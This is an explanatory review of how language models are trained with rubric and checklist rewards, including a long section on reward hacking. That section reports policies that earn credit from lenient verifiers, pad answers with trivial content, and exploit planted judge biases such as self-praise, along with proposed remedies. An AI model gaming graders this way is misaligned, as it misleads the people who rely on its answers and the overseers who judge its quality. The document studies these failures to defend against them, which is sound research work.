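Showing the judge the reference answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points gained, and turning that answer into a rubric adds the other 4.2. Rubrics written by 262 physicians did no better than those a model wrote from good answers, which is encouraging for teams without access to that many experts. The 1.1-point difference between them is too small to interpret, because what appears to be the same setup as the last row scored 37.2% in another of the paper's tables.

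In that second set of runs, models trained with only the essential rubric items scored 34.9%. Removing the labels that marked items as essential, important or optional from the full rubrics raised the score slightly, to 38.8%, and removing the faults left it at 37.2%. Having enough criteria therefore seems to matter more than their exact weights, at least when the judge weighs the criteria itself. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model-written faults were too generic to be useful.

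### Checklists compared with reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), written partly by researchers at Apple, applies the idea to ordinary user requests instead of expert questions. To build each checklist, the researchers had four small models answer a request, with varying success. A 72-billion-parameter model then wrote yes-or-no questions about the ways an answer could fail, each with a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers made 130,000 checklists this way. When they compared 50 sets by hand, they preferred the checklists drawn from flawed answers 56% of the time and those drawn from the request alone 38%.

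The 72-billion-parameter model also grades the responses. It scores each item from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 scores per item to reduce noise. Language models are poor at judging things like whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, so for such items the model also writes a short program, and the method averages the program's result with the model's score.

The scores are used for offline training with DPO. The starting model writes two answers to each request, and the one with the higher weighted average becomes the preferred answer. Only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item go into training. This could keep pairs in which the two answers have similar totals but one ignores a requirement.

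The table compares rewards for the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two tests of following detailed instructions.

| Source of the preference pairs | IFEval (average) | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| The same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

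The fourth row is the closest to a controlled test, because it uses the same 72-billion-parameter judge, nearly the same instructions and the same 25 samples. The policy got worse on both tests in that row, but improved on both when the judge scored with checklists. The programs that check exact requirements probably explain part of the difference on IFEval, which consists of such requirements.

The paper's title overstates its results. The checklists beat the reward models clearly on IFEval but only narrowly on InFoBench. On AlpacaEval, which measures general preference, the Skywork reward model did much better. But checklists were the only reward that improved scores on all five benchmarks in the study. The researchers also had to add the same criterion to every checklist, requiring a direct answer without excessive or off-topic material, because early policies sometimes wrote an overview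 of an answer instead of the answer itself.

### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric loses its value as the policy improves. Once every answer in a GRPO group meets a criterion, that criterion no longer helps to rank them.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) keep replacing such criteria in *DR Tulu*. (This is a different group from the Shao and colleagues who developed DeepSeekMath-V2.) DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and scientific papers before writing a long report with citations. Before training, they search for material on each question and use it to create a first set of criteria, which stays in use throughout training.

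At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's reports on a question, along with what the policy found in its searches, and proposes new criteria. Some reward useful information that not all the reports contain. Others penalize bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate. GPT-4.1-mini scores each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The system keeps only the newer criteria whose scores vary most across the reports, and always drops those on which all the reports score the same.

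The rubric writer has an advantage over the policy here because it works from several attempts and sets of search results at once. If only one of eight reports mentions a relevant drug trial, the rubric writer can make that trial a criterion for judging all eight.

| Benchmark | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (scientific literature) | 72.3 | 88.3 |
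| HealthBench | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearchBench | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| Average | 53.9 | 65.6 |

The average is slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI Deep Research, a commercial service that costs about a thousand times as much per question. The service's scores on two of the four tests come from samples of only 100 questions. Training took a lot of compute, with 27,000 GPU-hours for the final run.

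Most of the 11.7-point gain remained when the researchers kept only the first set of criteria instead of changing them. The average was at most 2 points lower, although the gap was widening as training went on. A shorter experiment of 500 steps compared kinds of fixed criteria. The average rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with one general rubric, to 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote from memory, and to 56.7 with criteria based on a search. The rise to 56.7 came almost entirely from ScholarQA-CS2, which rose by 9.4 points while the other three benchmarks stayed level or fell slightly. These runs used only questions about scientific literature, so criteria of this kind may not carry over well to other subjects without varied training data.

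The method does not depend on a stronger model, though. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, wrote the criteria and judged answers against them, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when the GPT models did both.

Yu and colleagues have the policy write a rubric and then an answer in the same output. The reward checks the answer against both that rubric and a prepared one. To stop the policy from writing only a few trivial criteria, part of the reward is highest for ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. On three instruction-following benchmarks, their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 3.9 points more than models trained on the prepared rubrics alone, which scored about 54. The model is still end-to-end because it writes the rubric and answer in one pass, but the rubric makes each output longer.

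### A hundred thousand generated rubrics

The largest reported gains come from *RubricHub*, a project by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. (They are not the Li and colleagues who developed KLCF.) They generated rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. The medical and writing prompts average more than 30 criteria each.

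Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each write candidate criteria after reading a sample answer and a list of rules for good rubrics. Another step merges the candidates and removes duplicates. A model then compares two of the best answers and adds criteria for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. For example, a check that a program is correct might become a check that it handles an unusual input efficiently. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, earns only about 60% of the available points on these rubrics.

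Li and colleagues started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model not yet trained as an assistant. In one stage, they trained it to imitate 30,000 answers by GPT-5.1, each the best of six according to the rubric. In the other, they used reinforcement learning, where each criterion was judged met or not met and the reward was a weighted sum of those verdicts. An open model, gpt-oss-120B, judged most criteria, and simple programs checked others, such as word counts.

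| Training | HealthBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard (chat) | Creative writing | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 49.5 | 5.2 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| Imitation only | 44.4 | 80.0 | 34.9 | 66.9 | 45.8 |
| Reinforcement only | 66.2 | 85.0 | 65.6 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 69.3 | 92.6 | 74.4 | 70.4 | 58.5 |
| Alibaba's own assistant version | 46.7 | 85.6 | 21.0 | 64.6 | 51.1 |

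The final HealthBench score is above GPT-5's 67.2, even though the policy has only 14 billion parameters. That does not make the policy a better source of medical advice in general, because HealthBench is itself a rubric test, and a policy trained to cover 30 criteria per answer is well prepared for it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the policy scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7. The final stage also ran separately for each of the five subject areas, so the row combines the results of several specialised models.

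The fairest comparison is with Alibaba's own assistant version of the same model. The rubric-trained models beat it on every test in the table. Imitation worked better than reinforcement only on creative writing, perhaps because a list of requirements captures less of what makes a story good.

Having rubrics matters more than the elaborate way of writing them. Training with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote without the extra steps raised the policy's HealthBench score from 22.8 to 60.9. Adding sample answers and rules raised it to 63.8, merging several models' criteria to 65.0, and adding the harder criteria to 66.2. However, the quality of the rubrics can make a large difference. When Li and colleagues kept Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions but wrote new rubrics for them, the trained policy's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1.

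Adding negative criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to graders' poor accuracy on those criteria. The choice of grader also matters for positive criteria. On 940 criteria, a 7-billion-parameter grader agreed with people only moderately (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), while graders with 30 billion parameters or more reached 0.74 to 0.80. Training with the smallest grader gave a HealthBench score of 60.3.

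### What companies say about their own training

Technical reports show a gradual move toward written criteria. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own judgments, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model that was trained on human preference data and writes out its reasoning. By November 2026, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) described reinforcement learning with automatically checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of training.

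That last paper trained five add-ons for NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super, each on a different set of tasks. Training on single requests with detailed constraints raised the score on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, by 8.3 points. Before training, the model tended to answer the latest message without following conditions from earlier ones. The result suggests that learning to satisfy explicit requirements can carry over to a new setting. It is weak evidence for rubrics in particular, because the paper groups rubric-graded rewards with automatic checks.

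In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen application team give an unmodified language model written principles for making rubrics. The model identifies how two answers differ, writes weighted criteria for those differences, and scores the first answer against the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). The first answer's reward is the weighted average of its scores. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and the scores are +1, −1 and +2, the reward is (3 − 2 + 2)/6, or 0.5.

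Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers would take 120 comparisons, so the system picks one answer at random and compares the other 15 with it. Programs check requirements that have a definite answer, such as format and length. The team can change what it rewards by editing the principles, without retraining a reward model. Jia and colleagues report consistent gains on public benchmarks and in Alibaba's internal tests, but these results do not show that Alibaba trained its released Qwen models this way.

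Baichuan's medical models remain the clearest case of a company training a released model on rubrics and explaining how. Li and colleagues also cite the reports on Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as examples of rubric-based evaluation. The criteria and their weights would be the most useful details for a company to publish about its product, since they determine what the model learns to include and which mistakes go unpenalized.

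## How models exploit rubrics, and the remedies tried

A policy can raise its rubric score in two ways without writing better answers. It can exploit the verifier by earning credit for criteria its answers don't meet. Or it can exploit gaps in the rubric by meeting the listed criteria while its answers get worse in ways no criterion covers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

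The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the open model gpt-oss-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers, but its grades were not used in training. On answers Qwen produced before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120B agreed on 92% of the criteria in each domain.

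### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the verifier had started crediting since the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject.

| Subject | Verifier | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
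| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | gpt-oss-120B | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Using a larger policy didn't help. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% on medical prompts and rose by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate can rise without answers getting worse. It ignores criteria that the policy already met, and it would also rise if real improvements ran out while the verifier kept making random mistakes. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's rubric score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped only to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. With the stronger verifier, it ended at 31.6%. The weak verifier therefore limited how good the policy became and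 then made it slightly worse, but the policy kept most of its early gain.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the verifier made. The answers and the first two criteria in the table are invented.

| Verifier's mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Recommends testing both potassium and kidney function | Recommends testing potassium |
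| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | States that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy | Tells the patient to mention any pregnancy to the doctor |
| Accepts a related point instead of the exact one | 29.4% | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | Says that pregnancy affects the blood |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120B, but each type made up nearly the same share of both verifiers' mistakes, and those shares barely changed during training. The most common mistake was accepting a response that met only part of a requirement, even though both verifiers had instructions to require every part. Writing one requirement per criterion should prevent some of these mistakes.

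### Which errors a policy finds

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes CHERRL, a test environment with one planted bias at a time. One judge scored the answer, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if it detected a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a set format.

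Qwen3-4B, trained with each bias on instruction-following prompts and on health questions, learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. On the instruction-following prompts, it began exploiting the favored words around step 116, the format around step 301 and self-praise around step 478.

This order matches how closely each feature was associated with good answers early on. In the first 60 steps, the odds of finding the favored words were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53. A plausible explanation is that a feature that already appears in good answers gets reinforced along with them, so the policy finds the bonus sooner, but six runs are too few to establish a rule. The self-praise bonus also made the policy worse on HealthBench, where it scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training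 without a planted bias.

CHERRL still relies on a model to measure the true quality of an answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate it exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. The model being trained, which has 4 billion parameters, explains each decision by citing the features that caused it. Because the rules are code, a program can work out which features affected each decision.

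The researchers then trained the policy with deliberately flawed verifiers. One checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, and one from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised it to an average of 0.87.

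Other flaws did little harm. With a language model as the verifier, the true score reached 0.865, because GRPO-style training depends mainly on how explanations are ranked, and the verifier usually ranked them correctly even when its scores were off.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that verifiers that err towards acceptance are more dangerous than those that err towards rejection. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the policy, the accepting verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage. They therefore advise making a verifier too strict if it must err in one direction. The final scores support this advice less clearly. A verifier that misread each feature 15% of the time tended to score explanations too low, yet two runs with it ended at 0.68 and 0.65, about as bad as the padding. In ten further comparisons on different software and hardware, the verifier that ignored irrelevant features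 always lowered the true score relative to exact training, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally.

Their most practical suggestion is to test the verifier before training by measuring how often it prefers the worse of two prepared explanations. The verifier that led to padding did so 21% of the time. A verifier that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision preferred the worse one 50% of the time, no better than chance. To test a medical rubric this way, someone would first have to establish which of the two answers is worse.

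### A signal for when to stop

Regrading answers with three frontier models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only the policy and the rubrics, which they call the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each question. They then calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

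gap = average without the rubric − average with the rubric

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy now writes much as it would if it were given the rubric.

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising until about the end of the run. The gap peaked, coming closest to zero, in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. For three sizes of policy trained on medical prompts, stopping when the gap peaked left the panel's score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its own peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when stopping at the peak of the training reward. The gap was a good signal for when to stop, though stopping late lowered the score only slightly in these runs.

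The gap can't reveal a flaw in the rubric itself, because it measures only how closely the policy's normal answers resemble answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the gap kept improving to the end, even though that run produced the clearest evidence of answers getting worse.

### Better rubric scores, worse answers

The panel of three models preferred answers from the model trained in that run to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it judged without them.

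| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In the comparison without rubrics, the judges had instructions to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is reasonable but may have favored the original model. No people rated the answers. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

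Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward additions too much and penalize errors too little. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. During training, the weighted share of "presence" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant statement it might make.

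This evidence is correlational, since no run changed the balance of criteria. When the policy met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answers also tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false didn't rise (−0.01), which suggests that the added text was about as accurate as the rest. Adding penalties may not be an easy fix, since negative criteria lowered the HealthBench score in the RubricHub experiments.

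### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. The paper tests this with Qwen3-4B and medical rubrics from RubricHub, using two measures. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each prompt. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, which check whether the answer gets the main decision right and states it clearly.

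After ordinary rubric training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in a long text.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, has a model sort the criteria into two to five groups before training. For a medical emergency, one group might cover ruling out dangerous causes and another where to send the patient. The model rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets all of the group's criteria and the failure clause does not apply.

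Suppose a group has three criteria, each with weight 1. The policy meets each of the two easy ones 90% of the time and the hard one 20% of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 to the expected score before normalization. If all three must hold, the expected score is

3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.486

Raising the rate on one of the easy criteria to 100% now adds 0.054, while raising the rate on the hard criterion to 30% adds 0.243, or 4.5 times as much.

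The table compares this method with other changes to the reward, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

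Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so missing criteria can't fully explain the loss. Shorter answers recovered almost none of it. But having the judge read the whole rubric and give one score worked as well as ProRubric, and it needs no groups or failure clauses. This method, called implicit aggregation, also did best for Gunjal and colleagues. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness and the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

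ProRubric still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's. It adds the groups' scores together, so the policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. The policy's answers were also about three times as long as the untrained model's. Fine-tuning on RubricHub's example answers, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric on HealthBench, but lowered accuracy on medical exam questions. Grouping also creates requirements with many parts. The verifiers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments often credited such requirements when an answer met only some of the parts, so a weak verifier could undo some of the benefit of grouping.

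### Repairing the rubric before training

Another approach is to look for gaps in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write a bad answer that meets every criterion. A second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses points. A reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

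In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the remedy is to add a check for that mistake.

On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the same model's unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. The rubrics hardly grew, with the average on one group of tests rising from 4.36 criteria to 4.66. When the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer, the first figure was 71.7% rather than 77.1%.

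Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three small models, which outperformed models trained with rival rubrics on 13 of 15 measures. Some differences were small, such as Qwen3-4B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, which was 42.4% compared with 42.2% for the next-best method. The researchers call their evidence on reward hacking indirect because it consists of good results after correcting for length and style. They didn't report whether the rubric score and an independent judgment diverged during training.

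The method can fix only the defects that the attacking model finds and the second model detects. Each repair can also be narrow, as in the France example, whereas a claim checker like Baichuan's covers false statements more generally.

### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed RubricArmor, randomly ignore some criteria at each training step. They score every answer in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. The verifier still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra verifier calls.

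They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy on different test sets every 20 steps. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria ignored | HealthBench-Hard, peak | Late average | ResearchQA, peak | Late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
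| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the late decline smaller but did not stop it. Training without dropout and stopping at the peak would have given a better model than training with dropout to step 600. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't afford a strong judge to find the peak.

It is also unclear why ignoring random criteria works. On average, it rewards the same answers as using every criterion, apart from a constant factor and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A shortcut still earns reward on average, but less reliably. Yang and colleagues suggest that this unreliability slows the policy most when an answer's advantage depends on a single criterion.

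Near-duplicate criteria make ordinary dropout less effective. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and ignores them together, so all three are ignored half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, depending on the model and subject.

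Nearly all of these results come from single runs. Only the 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts had two runs of each method. One pair of runs showed the 2.8-point gain, but in the other, ordinary dropout did better by 1.1 points. The later run with ordinary dropout scored 23.1, almost the same as the run without dropout (23.2). The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is harder to attribute to chance, but more runs are needed to check whether the small medical gains hold up.

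The DR Tulu researchers added new criteria during training, which is a more direct way to respond to what the policy learns. This gave slightly better overall benchmark scores than a fixed set of criteria, but those scores don't show how much reward hacking the new criteria prevented. The rubric writer can also penalize a bad behavior only after detecting it, and new criteria don't correct a verifier that misreads them.

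### Exact checks where possible

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, reduce verifier errors by using a program to check as many criteria as they can. (They are not the Yu and colleagues who developed Think-with-Rubrics.) Their method, from the Chinese company Huawei, trains models that answer questions about images. If a criterion requires the correct time on a clock, a language model extracts the time stated in the answer and a program compares it with the correct time. The extracting model isn't given the correct time, so it can't copy it by mistake. A judge handles criteria that need interpretation. It isn't given the image, because it might work out the solution from the image and credit an answer that never states it.

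The method also separates essential criteria from additional ones. If an answer fails any essential criterion, its reward is zero, so extra detail can't compensate.

To test the checker, the researchers wrote 1,000 bad answers, including some with no final answer and some designed to fool the checker. The table shows how often it gave undeserved credit.

| Checker | No final answer | Designed to fool it |
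|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Without the checking program | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| With the right answers and image visible | 15.7% | 22.4% |

All three versions were about 95% accurate on ordinary answers, so a test on those alone would not have shown the difference. A policy in training produces many unusual answers and repeats the ones that score well.

On three training sets, the resulting models averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 across 15 image benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for models rewarded only for the final answer. The untrained model scored 73.5. These results support adding criteria to a final-answer reward, but they don't show how much the safeguards improve on an ordinary rubric reward. The full method still gave undeserved credit to 18% of the answers designed to fool it. It also relies on other models to write the rubrics, and Yu and colleagues note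 that those models may leave out intermediate details that a good answer needs.

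## Grading written proofs by rubric and by step

A proof grader can't simply add up its verdicts, because a proof with one broken step doesn't prove its theorem, however good the other steps are. Medical answers are different in that one can miss a criterion and still help the patient.

A correct final answer doesn't show that a proof is sound. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) lists common ways in which language models reach right answers through bad reasoning. The models assume what they are meant to prove, check a few small cases instead of all of them, add assumptions to the problem, or invent plausible lemmas. Learning to get answers right doesn't teach a model to notice these faults. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman et al. (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems with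 final answers. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it became no better at telling which steps of a proof were correct.

### One gap in a six-step proof

The proof below is meant to show that infinitely many primes, such as 3, 7 and 11, leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The 7-point marking scheme is invented.

| Step | Sound? | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, and list them. | Yes | – |
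| 2. Multiply the listed primes together, multiply by 4 and subtract 1. The result, *N*, leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3. No listed prime divides *N*. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 4. *N* is odd, so each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3. | Yes | – |
| 5. At least one of these factors leaves remainder 3. | No reason given | 0 of 3 |
| 6. That factor is missing from the list, which contradicts step 1. | Yes, given step 5 | 1 of 1 |

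Step 5 is true but needs a reason. A product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1, so *N* must have a prime factor of the other kind. Three rules for combining the verdicts give very different scores. If the policy adds six trivial but true steps, only the average changes.

| Rule | Score | Score with six trivial steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the steps | 5/6, or 0.83 | 11/12, or 0.92 |
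| Weakest step | 0 | 0 |
| Marking scheme | 4/7, or 0.57 | 4/7, or 0.57 |

The gap matters because a similar argument fails at the same step. If "remainder 3" is replaced with "remainder 1" throughout and step 2 adds 1 instead of subtracting it, the six steps seem to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1. That statement is also true, but step 5 no longer follows. For example, 21 leaves remainder 1, while its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. The average for this broken proof is also 5/6, and a check of the conclusion alone would pass both versions.

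The weakest-step rule fails both, but it gives no credit for progress, so on a hard problem every proof in a GRPO group may score zero. A marking scheme gives partial credit without rewarding padding, though someone has to decide beforehand which steps matter.

A proof can also fail without containing a false step. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts reviewed 137 proofs from user studies. They found wrong steps in 57, often only one or a few, and another 24 were incomplete although every step was correct. To catch those 24, a grader has to check whether the steps together prove the theorem, as well as whether each step is correct.

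### Labels for every step

Step-level supervision began with ordinary mathematics problems. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of step and outcome feedback for a natural-language task in 2022. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues scaled up step-level feedback with PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human-labelled solution steps.

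Later projects avoided the cost of human labels by having a model finish a solution many times from a given step. If the continuations often reached the right answer, the step counted as good. This doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to check.

### Marking schemes out of seven

Graders at mathematics olympiads have long scored proofs from 0 to 7, and several model graders use the same scale. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built ProofBench, a set of 435 expert-graded, model-written proofs of 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high-quality.

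One problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. Its grading scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later stages. A proof with a flaw in the last stage can score at most 5, and one that stops after the first of the three can score at most 3. Stating theorems or working through specific examples earns nothing on its own. These caps and zero-credit items limit the score of a flawed or incomplete proof, somewhat as the weakest-step rule does, but still allow partial credit.

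Ma and colleagues tested how much this material helps a grader. The table shows results for o3, their strongest grading model.

| What o3 saw besides the problem and proof | Average error, in points | Within one point of the expert grade | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 49.5% | 0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | 0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
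| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |

Taking the median of five runs lowered the average error to 0.93. For comparison, experts who graded the same proof were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

When o3 graded without a grading scheme or reference solution, it overrated the worst proofs most, adding an average of 1.7 points to those worth 0 to 2. A policy learning to write proofs will produce many proofs this weak. Some graders also gave their own proofs inflated scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.4 points but slightly underrated o3's, which is a reason not to let a model grade proofs from its own model family during training.

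In one comparison, the 0-to-7 scale helped in choosing among proofs. For 29 problems with 16 candidate proofs each, the proofs that o3 picked with the full method had an average expert grade of 4.14. A grader limited to "correct" or "incorrect" picked proofs averaging 2.48, and perfect choices would have averaged 4.62. But Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the seven-point scale with other models and data. They suggest that it mainly helps identify the best of several incorrect proofs.

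The schemes can also work with a fairly small grader. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) generated similar schemes for training a prover and found that a 20-billion-parameter grader did nearly as well as a 120-billion-parameter one, but Qwen3 models in the same size range could not reliably apply every item. Other projects use fewer grades. Experts on *QEDBENCH* (2026) give 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for a minor oversight in the exposition.

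### DeepSeek's verifier and the check on its complaints

The verifier that Shao and colleagues built for DeepSeekMath-V2 grades a proof without a reference solution or a marking scheme for the particular problem. It lists any faults, then gives the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or critical gap. The proof about primes with remainder 3 might get 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the verifier classes the missing reason as an omitted detail or a critical gap. The version for remainder 1 should get 0.

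To train the verifier, experts scored model-written proofs on the same scale. Its reward was

1 − |its score − the expert's score|

so a score of 0.5 for a worthless proof still earned 0.5. The trouble is that this formula ignores the list of faults. A verifier could reject the primes proof because of an imaginary mistake in step 2 and earn the full reward.

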